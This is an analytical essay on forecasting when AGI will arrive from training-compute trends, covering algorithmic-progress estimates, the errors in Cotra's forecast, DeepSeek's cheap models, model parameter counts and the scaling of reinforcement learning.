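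Benchmarks can also make progress look faster than it is. Developers tune their models for popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. Scher's index includes many tasks that require software tools, which almost nobody trained models to use in 2023, so the old models look worse than they were. If the gains don't carry over to other work, a forecast based on them will put AGI too early. Anson Ho makes only a small allowance for this, because models generalise to some extent.

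Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they write out long workings before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Ho cites an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models on science and maths tests was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. A forecaster can fairly count this gain as a lower training requirement, but then has to allow for more computation every time the system does a task.

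### Gains that grow with scale

OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of about a million in that time. But the two models have similar designs, and it's hard to name the inventions that could account for so large a drop.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the improvements behind the efficiency gain estimated in the 2024 study. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most removals less than doubled the compute. Together, the improvements made the modern design 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before transformers, whereas multiplying the separate gains would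 give 21.7. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer needed about eight times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to the transformers of 2020 cuts the compute needed 352-fold, and the Chinchilla correction cuts it a further 3.7-fold. The total reduction since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it, counted in orders of magnitude.

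The result extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. But if the result is even roughly right, a forecaster can't assume that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a fixed factor each year.

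Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, explains why by imagining that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger ones. The statistical method would record algorithmic progress every year, although the algorithm never changed. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold each year. If compute only doubled each year, the advantage would grow by about 27% a year. A forecast that assumes slower compute growth but keeps algorithmic progress at its historical rate will therefore be too early.

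The reference year also matters. Cotra stated her requirement in terms of 2020 methods, which already included the transformer, so its advantage over older networks couldn't lower that requirement further. Rates measured from 2012 may therefore be too fast for her purposes. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He admits he has no experience training language models.

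Measurements at small scale can also understate progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers testing it on small models might discard it. If AGI takes much larger training runs than anyone has tried, some current methods may save more compute at that scale than the measurements suggest, and forecasts would then predict AGI too late.

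### Better data

Anson Ho notes that models improved over the year before his 2026 article without much growth in training compute. Larger training runs therefore can't explain the improvement, though better data could. None of the statistical studies separates the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which presents an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, describes "algorithmic progress" as a misleading name for improvement that compute doesn't explain.

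In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tried to separate the effects of better data and better model recipes. It took a typical recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut compute 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, a forecaster who multiplies separately measured gains will overestimate the total.

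The researchers expected a low figure because some recipe changes help only in larger runs. But careful filtering probably matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare on useless text. So the split between data and methods could be quite different at the frontier.

Better data can lower the compute requirement, but a fall that comes from data may not continue at the same rate. Most of the datasets in the experiment are better selections from one archive of web pages, and developers can only filter a fixed archive so well. Text that helps a model answer multiple-choice questions may also do little to help it run a scientific project. Data also costs money that a FLOP count leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, according to Epoch AI, so the full cost of reaching a capability falls more slowly than the compute does.

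Byrnes tried to estimate how much different advances have cut the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-2. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes attributes a factor of eight to data, six to cheaper hardware, five to the learning algorithm and 2.5 to better use of the chips, but these are guesses he chose to fit the total. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

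### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

In 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, examined why Cotra's forecast was about 20 years too late. His numbers come from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the inputs to Cotra's model and a successor by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms improving 1.3-fold. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, as physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms improved threefold. Alexander concludes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close.

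He attributes the low estimate to the task: matching AlexNet was easy, with little left to improve, whereas frontier AI is hard. The evidence for this is mixed. Hernandez and Brown found almost the same halving time for a harder image-recognition target, 17 months instead of 16. Erdil and Besiroglu also studied image recognition but got nine months with a different method, although their margin of error includes 16. The choice of method may explain the low estimate as much as the difficulty of the task does.

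The claim about algorithms fits the years up to 2025 well, since Cotra's template was about right on physical compute. In her template, methods improve 1.4-fold a year. If they instead improve threefold a year, effective compute after five years is about 40 times higher than she expected. But that difference equals only about four years of growth at her rates. Most of the 20-year error comes from her assumptions about the years after 2025, when her template also slows the growth of spending.

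The medium-horizon anchor, which has a gap of 7.9 orders of magnitude in 2025, shows how much each assumption matters. The table changes one or both growth rates from that year on. All rows except the first leave out her limits on spending and on total algorithmic improvement.

| Assumption after 2025 | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|
| Cotra's template | 2044 |
| Methods improve 1.7-fold a year, the AlexNet rate | 2040 |
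| Methods improve threefold a year | 2035 |
| Methods improve fourfold a year, the translation rate | 2034 |
| Physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year | 2036 |
| Methods improve threefold and compute grows 3.6-fold | 2032 |

Correcting Cotra's figures for physical compute moves the date almost as much as correcting those for algorithms, at least until spending reaches her cap. Correcting the algorithmic rate has its full effect only if her limit on total improvement is also removed. She allowed a thousandfold gain for this anchor, which methods improving threefold a year would use up in just over six years. The slow growth she assumed in physical compute would then have to close the rest of the gap, and the date would return to around 2044. Alexander is right that she was too pessimistic about algorithms, but she would have had to change both the rate and the limit, and she had almost no evidence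 for either.

The threefold rate is uncertain. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in 2033 at Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1-fold, and in 2030 at Anson Ho's guess of tenfold. All three rates are faster than Cotra's.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that one bad input explained the error. The commenter suggested that social pressure may have more or less settled the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else, without meaning to deceive anyone, until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom in choosing the rate, since only one suitable study existed, and that even rounding its figure up would have given a date far too late.

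The AlexNet figure supports Alexander, since using it unchanged brings the date forward only to 2040. But the same study reported the much faster rate for translation, which was closer to what language models do, and that rate gives 2034. Cotra therefore had some grounds for choosing a faster rate, although the translation figure covered only three years and included the arrival of the transformer.

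The commenter also pointed to Cotra's 2022 update. She made about five changes that moved her forecast earlier, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, and attributed them mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events. If reasonable changes to other inputs could make the 2022 forecast earlier, similar choices could have kept the 2020 forecast late. This shows that the model left plenty of room for judgement, but not that Cotra used that room to reach an acceptable date, a suspicion the commenter admitted is very hard to disprove.

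## When an efficiency gain should change a forecast

Only the unexpected part of an efficiency gain should change a forecast. A forecaster who expects the compute requirement to fall threefold a year has already allowed for next year's threefold gain, so the forecast date should not change when that gain arrives. How much of a gain is unexpected depends on the rate the forecaster assumed, and estimates of that rate differ widely.

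### Expected and unexpected gains

Under probability theory, a forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of news, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 and thinks the coming year's research is equally likely to go well or badly. If a good year would raise the figure to 45%, a bad year must lower it to 35%. If both would raise it, the 40% forecast is already too low.

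Suppose a new model matches an 18-month-old one with a tenth of the training compute. A forecaster who assumed that efficiency triples every year already expected a 5.2-fold reduction (3^1.5). The unexpected part of the gain is therefore 10 ÷ 5.2, about 1.9-fold, or 0.28 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, so this makes the forecast date for AGI about three months earlier. Using the whole tenfold reduction would make it almost a year earlier, mostly by double-counting progress the forecast already included.

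The same model could move different forecasts in opposite directions. A forecaster who had accepted Anson Ho's guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year expected a 32-fold saving over 18 months, and should move the date about four months later. One who had expected no algorithmic progress should move it 1.8 years earlier.

### What the surprise implies for later years

The three-month figure assumes that the extra 1.9-fold gain is permanent and that methods keep improving threefold a year afterwards. But the gain may only have come early, since at threefold a year researchers would have achieved it within about seven months anyway. If progress then slows until the trend catches up, the forecast date doesn't change, unless AGI was less than seven months away.

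Methods may also be improving faster now. A tenfold gain in 18 months is 4.6-fold a year. If that rate continues, the date moves by much more, especially for people who think AGI is far off. The table is based on physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year.

| What happened | Gap of 5 orders of magnitude | Gap of 10 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| The gain came early | No change | No change |
| One-time extra gain | 3 months earlier | 3 months earlier |
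| Methods now improve 4.6-fold a year | 1 year earlier | 1.7 years earlier |

These explanations can't be told apart on the day the model comes out, but they imply different rates of progress over the following 12 months. Methods should improve only about 1.6-fold if the gain came early, threefold if it was a one-time gain, and 4.6-fold if the rate has risen. Until that year has passed, a forecaster can reasonably move part of the way from the old rate to the new one. Going halfway, in orders of magnitude, gives 3.7-fold a year.

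One reason to go less than halfway is that models make headlines when they beat the trend, so a forecaster who measures progress from those models alone will overestimate its speed.

### DeepSeek's cheap models

In December 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a language model called V3. Epoch AI reports that it performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) credits three techniques: a more compact way of storing what the model has computed about earlier text, a better mixture-of-experts design, and training the model to predict several tokens at once. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by adding a stage of reinforcement learning to V3. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at reasoning.

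DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. It later disclosed that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training its foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News's *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

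The $6 million covers the training of one model but not the research that led to it. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives outside estimates of V3's cost that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The $6 million is still the right figure for a compute-based forecast, because the compute requirement counts only the training of the finished model. Comparing it with an American company's total spending is a mistake, because that total also includes experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

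#### The market's reaction

Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in late January, apparently because investors expected companies to buy fewer chips if AI took less compute. But DeepSeek had published the cost of V3 a month earlier and had released R1 the week before. Zvi's *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, written as shares were falling, quotes one observer who took the delayed reaction as proof that markets aren't efficient. A chipmaker's share price also reflects expected profits, which could fall whether AGI was coming sooner or later.

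#### Was the saving on trend?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that AI companies regularly find improvements that cut the cost of a given capability, often by about 1.2-fold, sometimes by twofold and occasionally by tenfold. He guessed that together these improvements cut the cost about fourfold a year.

He compared DeepSeek's V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was seven to ten months older and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Given the trend in training costs, he expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost a third or a quarter as much by the time V3 came out. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a margin equivalent to halving the training cost. A training cost one-eighth of Sonnet's would therefore have been normal, and he concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

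Amodei rounded in his own favour. A fourfold yearly gain comes to a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over seven to ten months, so with his allowance for quality, V3 should have been about 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was five times cheaper, which fits the trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was eight times cheaper and beat the trend by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, which is worth one to three months.

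The factor of two is harder to check. Amodei runs a competitor, was writing in defence of limits on chip exports to China, and gave no exact cost for Sonnet. But there was some independent support for rating V3 lower. In Zvi's *DeepSeek v3*, Aidan McLau reports that V3 did much worse on his benchmark than on similar ones.

Epoch AI also called V3 an ordinary case of algorithmic progress, but its comparison with Llama 3 405B makes the saving look unusual. Meta had released Llama only five months earlier. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, it should have fallen 1.6-fold in that time, not tenfold, and a surprise that large would bring a forecast forward by about nine months. But Llama was probably a poor baseline. Meta had built a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token, when mixture-of-experts models were already common. Some of DeepSeek's advantage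 therefore came from avoiding computation that other developers had also learned to avoid.

#### Other readings of DeepSeek

*China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* treats R1 as strange evidence because people had for years attributed AI progress to ever-increasing scale, yet a company with a reported 100 to 150 engineers had come close to matching o1. Amodei answered that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a short time several companies could produce such models. If he is right, R1 is weak evidence about how much compute later gains will take.

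A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong copy of the essay, thought Amodei had ignored the important part: R1-Zero, another DeepSeek model, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first studying worked examples. The team behind the ARC Prize, a contest built around a reasoning benchmark, called R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. It suggested that developers could do without one kind of human-made data, which a comparison of training costs would not show. The commenter wondered whether the big American companies already knew this. If they did, R1-Zero was news to outside forecasters but did not put the leading developers any closer to AGI.

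People who doubt the trend have more reason to be surprised by V3. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes rejects both Epoch AI's and Amodei's claims of exponential gains in training efficiency. Someone who shares his view can't dismiss a large saving as the usual yearly improvement, but could still attribute it to better data or a bad comparison.

#### Did forecasters change their dates?

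Amodei did not change his forecast. He still expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, because his calculations had always included falling costs. Other people's forecasts did shorten in early 2025, but Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, connects this with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. In the second half of the year, forecasts lengthened again, to later dates than people had predicted before those models appeared.

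Writers disagreed about the evidence as a whole. *The Game Board has been Flipped* argued that recent developments should shorten timelines. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* disputed an older argument that AI would pass quickly from the level of a very unintelligent person to Einstein's because their brains differ so little. A forecaster who thinks the gap between those levels is large can accept all of DeepSeek's reported costs and still forecast a late arrival for AGI.

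DeepSeek's next releases caused less excitement. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory*, a reading list on the company, includes Zvi's piece on the May 2025 update to R1, titled "DeepSeek-R1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment". It also lists a report that R2's launch had stalled because the chief executive was unhappy with its progress. The company released V3.1 and an experimental V3.2 that year instead. If V3 had marked the start of much faster progress, a second large surprise should have followed within a year or so. The lack of one is consistent with a gain that came early or happened only once, but public attention is a poor measure of efficiency, and one company's schedule can slip for many reasons.

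### What developers do with the savings

A developer who finds a method that is twice as efficient can train the same model for half the money or a better model for the same money. In Amodei's made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. With the new method, a company could reach 60% for $50 million or about 66% for $100 million. Amodei says that companies choose the better model because greater intelligence is worth so much to them, and that they often increase their budgets as well.

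Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion but warns against relying on the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption. This sometimes happens with water, but when cars use less fuel, drivers mostly save the money, and efficiency gains tend to reduce energy use in general. Which pattern AI follows depends on whether anything valuable is left to buy with the savings.

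Between 1945 and 2006 the price of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy after the dot-com crash. People who already had a computer and a phone got little from a second one. Epoch AI expects demand for AI to take longer to level off because AI could replace labour, which receives about 60% of American GDP, roughly a hundred times what the country spent on computing hardware in early 2025.

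Whether an efficiency gain should change a forecast also depends on the type of gain. DeepSeek's techniques should also improve models much larger than V3, which makes large training runs more attractive. Distillation mainly gives more people access to capabilities that the leading developers already have.

If developers did cut spending, a lower compute requirement might not bring AGI any closer. Suppose the gap is five orders of magnitude and a new method unexpectedly removes one of them. At recent growth rates, the wait falls from 4.8 years to 3.9. If developers cut their training budgets to a tenth and then increase them as fast as before, they get the same models for less money and the wait is still 4.8 years. If they keep their budgets but stop increasing them, compute grows only as chips improve, by 49% a year, and AGI takes 6.2 years, longer than it would have taken without the new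 method.

Efficiency gains such as DeepSeek's haven't led the largest developers to stop increasing their spending on compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have both increased theirs several times over since 2023. This doesn't prove that efficiency gains caused the increase, because AI was also getting more useful and investors had other reasons to fund it.

### When the surprises keep coming

A forecaster can apply the rule correctly and still be wrong if the original expectation was too pessimistic. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022), porby's entry for a forecasting essay prize, argued that many people were in this position. It started from the claim that researchers had "captured way too much of intelligence with way too little effort". GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which rules out many calculations, and OpenAI had built it mostly by enlarging a design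 that was hardly new.

Around 2008, porby would have guessed that AGI would arrive in 2080 or 2090. The guess moved to 2050 after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat professional Go players, and to about 2030 by 2022. porby suggested that other people test their own forecasts by undoing each revision and checking whether they once believed the resulting date. Someone whose revised forecast was 2080, and who had been surprised by as many years as porby, would have started at around 2135. If they never believed in a date that late, they either saw the progress coming or didn't revise enough when it came. porby suspected that many had settled on a date that didn't sound too crazy.

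Anyone who expects to move their forecast earlier next year should move it now. porby reasoned this way when choosing 2050, explicitly thinking that it would be silly to predict another revision.

The test is good at showing that someone never worked out their forecast date, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is near. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would see three independent surprises in a row all point to an earlier date about one time in eight. The surprises from AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 probably weren't independent, since someone who underrated large neural networks would have been surprised by all three. Correcting that one belief removes the reason to expect more surprises. Anyone who simply extrapolated the shortening of timelines in early 2025 would also have missed the reversal later that year.

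Another objection is that a machine's success at a task may show that the task needed less intelligence than people thought. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* gives no weight to a language model applying a rule of logic or making an analogy. It would count deep understanding, such as finding new instances of an idea and reshaping it to fit new constraints. The objection is fair for any single achievement but less convincing when the same kind of model succeeds at many unrelated tasks. It also obliges sceptics to say in advance what would change their minds.

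porby wanted sceptics to do that, and thought that people whom progress hadn't surprised should be able to predict the next few years. The AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, collects forecasts of the coming year's progress so that people can compare them with what happened.

What the surprise was about also matters for a compute-based forecast. Someone in 2020 might have correctly predicted what a model with Grok 4's training compute could do, but thought nobody would pay to train one. They would have been wrong about spending, but their estimate of the compute needed for AGI may have been fine.

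## Whether human-level AI needs a model the size of the brain

Cotra expected a transformative model to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, based on the brain's estimated computation. No developer has disclosed a model with more than a fiftieth as many. If 10¹³ parameters, the bottom of the range she considered, were enough, her formula would put the training compute about 450 times lower. That would bring the forecast forward by seven or eight years at the growth rates in her best guess, or by two and a half years at the recent rate.

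### Sizes since GPT-3

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Where the figure comes from | Cotra's figure is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Disclosed | 1,700 times |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | Disclosed | 560 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Unconfirmed estimate | 170 times |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 200 billion | Inferred from speed and price | 1,500 times |
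| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 400 billion | Inferred from speed and price | 750 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | Disclosed | 450 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 trillion | Disclosed | 100 times |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1.5 or 4.7 trillion | Inferred from knowledge | 200 or 64 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Disclosed | 190 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 3.5 trillion | Inferred from knowledge | 86 times |
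| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Disclosed | 110 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 10 trillion | Rumour | 30 times |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence such as price and speed. A larger model usually costs more to run and produces text more slowly. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) noted that OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and delivered 100 to 150 tokens a second, while the older GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and produced at most 55 tokens a second. Erdil modeled the cost of running the chips and guessed that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

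Another way to estimate a closed model's size is to measure how many obscure facts it knows. A fact such as the founding year of a minor museum can't be worked out by reasoning, so the model has to store it, and each parameter can hold only a few bits. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 such questions to 93 models of known size, fitted a line relating score to size, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. The estimates have wide error bars. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

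Even that range may be too narrow. The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found that the scoring code did something the paper said it didn't, and that 131 questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but the critics didn't trust that figure either. Li's method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer, which is probably why it puts Claude Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion.

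The Grok models allow a rare check of Li's method. Thompson, who keeps a table of model sizes, quotes xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 both use a 3-trillion-parameter model and that Grok 5 has 6 trillion. Li's revised estimate for Grok 4 is 2 trillion, which is within a factor of two of Musk's figure. The figure for GPT-6 rests on much weaker evidence, leaks from the summer of 2026 that Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* collected.

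### Why models shrank and then grew again

Parameter counts rose more than a thousandfold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and another tenfold by GPT-4. Erdil calculated that the trend after GPT-3 would have produced models of nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, the leading models were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

Models became smaller largely because ChatGPT was so popular. Running the model for so many users became a large part of developers' costs, so they trained smaller models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. They also used distillation, and Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both probably learned from larger models. The Chinchilla result was another reason to make models smaller.

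Two newer practices added to the pressure to keep models small. Developers were starting to have models write out their working before answering, and a model that writes ten tokens of working for every token the user sees has to be cheap and fast to run. They were also starting to use models to write training data, which let them spend more compute on each training token without making the model larger.

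Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, since developers could switch to the Chinchilla recipe only once and very small models probably have limits. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold in three years. The second forecast looks reasonable so far. The size of the largest model with published weights rose about fourfold in 19 months, from 671 billion parameters (DeepSeek-V3) to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3).

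Hardware with more memory has made larger models easier to run. The eight-chip Nvidia servers common until 2025 have about one terabyte of memory each, while the racks that have replaced them have 14 to 20. Kimi K3 stores each parameter in about half a byte, so it needs about 1.4 terabytes and wouldn't fit on one of the older servers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of the model, recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips.

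Model size grew by an average of 57% a year from GPT-3 to Kimi K3. At that rate, models would reach Cotra's figure in about 2036, though nobody is aiming for that size.

### Total and active parameters

Most of the recent models in the table are mixtures of experts, which complicates any comparison with a brain. An ordinary language model passes each token through a series of layers, and much of each layer is a block of parameters that works on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers replace that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and add a router, a small component that scores the experts for each token and sends it to the highest-scoring few. Kimi K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8%. Moonshot AI's model card lists 104 billion active parameters, or 3.7% of the total. The parameter share is higher because some parts of the model, such as attention, still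 process every token.

All the experts have to be held in memory, so the total number of parameters determines how much hardware the model needs and how much information it can store. The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token takes. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute, although V4-Pro has more than half as many total parameters as Grok 4.

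If parameters correspond to synapses, the brain is 36 to 360 times the size of Kimi K3. The gap in computation is larger. With 104 billion active parameters, the model does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At ten tokens a second, the fastest pace Cotra considered, it does 2 × 10¹² operations a second, about a five-hundredth of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Cotra assumed a model ten times the size of the brain, so Kimi K3 has about 1% of the parameters she expected but only 0.02% of the computation.

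The smaller figure matters more for her forecast, because training compute depends on the computation done per token. But it isn't clear how much data a mixture-of-experts model needs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 20 tokens per total parameter, which is the Chinchilla ratio, but about 650 per active parameter.

Li found that a model's total parameter count predicts its factual knowledge better than its active parameter count does. The critics thought the comparison exaggerated the difference, since most of the models tested had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, too narrow a range for a good test. The typical prediction error was only about 13% larger with the active count.

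### What the extra parameters are for

Small models have become much better at reasoning but hardly any better at recalling obscure facts. Li found that models of a given size improved by about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but by only about a tenth of a point a month on obscure facts, a gain that could be chance. Scientific American gives an example of the improvement in reasoning. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on the MMLU exam questions had 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could do it.

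This weakens the case that human-level AI needs a brain-sized model. People know very few of the facts in Li's test, and a program can look them up. Reasoning, which may be what current AI lacks, seems to need fewer parameters every year.

Small models also do well at longer tasks. *K2-Horizon (2026)* describes a model with 375 billion parameters (23 billion active), an 800th of the number Cotra expected. The model performs about as well as some closed models on tasks that require using software tools over many steps, though those aren't the strongest closed models, and it does less well at browsing the web.

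Without written-out reasoning, even large models can do only short tasks. *Think Fast (2026)* measured models' time horizons when they had to answer directly. The best open model, Kimi K2.5, managed tasks that take a person about 66 seconds. Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, managed 63 seconds, although Kimi K2.5 is more than 30 times larger. The measurements are noisy (Kimi K2.6 scored half as well as K2.5 despite beating it on most other tests), but they suggest that on longer tasks much of a model's ability comes from the reasoning it writes down.

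### More practice and longer answers

Developers have therefore put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to work through problems at length, and into running the finished model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs (2025)* reports that DeepSeek spent 100,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the compute used for its initial training. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggested that reinforcement learning took about as much compute as initial training.

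The best share seems to rise with model size. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that it rose from about 20% of compute at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Extending that trend to a trillion parameters gives about half, which happens to match Grok 4's share, but the extrapolation covers more than a thousandfold increase in size.

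A small model can partly make up for its size by doing more computation during use, which a forecaster who looks only at model size would miss. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. Kimi K3 does about as many in writing 17 million tokens, which would cost about $260 at Moonshot's price. Nobody knows whether that many operations are as useful in a small model as in a brain, and on some problems a small model may make no progress however long it runs.

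#### Ord's case for slower progress

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that improving AI through reinforcement learning takes a very large amount of compute, and that forecasts of AGI's arrival should therefore be later. OpenAI had published two charts of o1's results on a maths contest. Running the model for 100 times longer on the problems raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times more reinforcement learning raised its score only from about 33% to 66%, about half as many points. Ord concluded that matching the gain from the longer running time would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

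Other researchers had estimated that increasing ordinary training compute a hundredfold, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves a model as much as increasing the compute it uses for thinking roughly a thousandfold. Ord estimated that the same improvement would then take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He attributed this to how little the model learns from each long attempt, the same difficulty that Cotra's horizon length describes.

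Ord thought reinforcement learning had seemed to improve models for little extra compute only because developers started with so little of it. Increasing it from 1% of the initial training compute to 10% raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. He expected perhaps one more jump after GPT-5 that would add little to the total. Developers would then have to rely on models thinking for longer, which takes more compute every time someone uses the model.

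Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so reasoning that is expensive now won't stay expensive, and that the data on reinforcement learning were limited. The second objection is serious, because Ord's slopes come mostly from a single company, OpenAI, whose charts covered one maths contest and had the numbers removed from the compute axis. The slope may also depend on the method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that different methods level off at different scores, and that some methods that look best at small scale do worse at large scale.

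The 2026 results don't show the slowdown Ord expected. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* tracks an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 10 points a year. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, a rise of 15 points a year since GPT-5.

That doesn't settle whether Ord was right about reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL environments and RL for science*, credited it with major gains, and Xiaomi's experience is consistent with this. According to *MiMo-V2.6 (2026)*, the company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, whose score on a programming test rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6. A smaller model gained 17 points for $0.9 million. But these are small sums for the leading developers, and Ord accepted that reinforcement learning is worthwhile while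 it is cheap.

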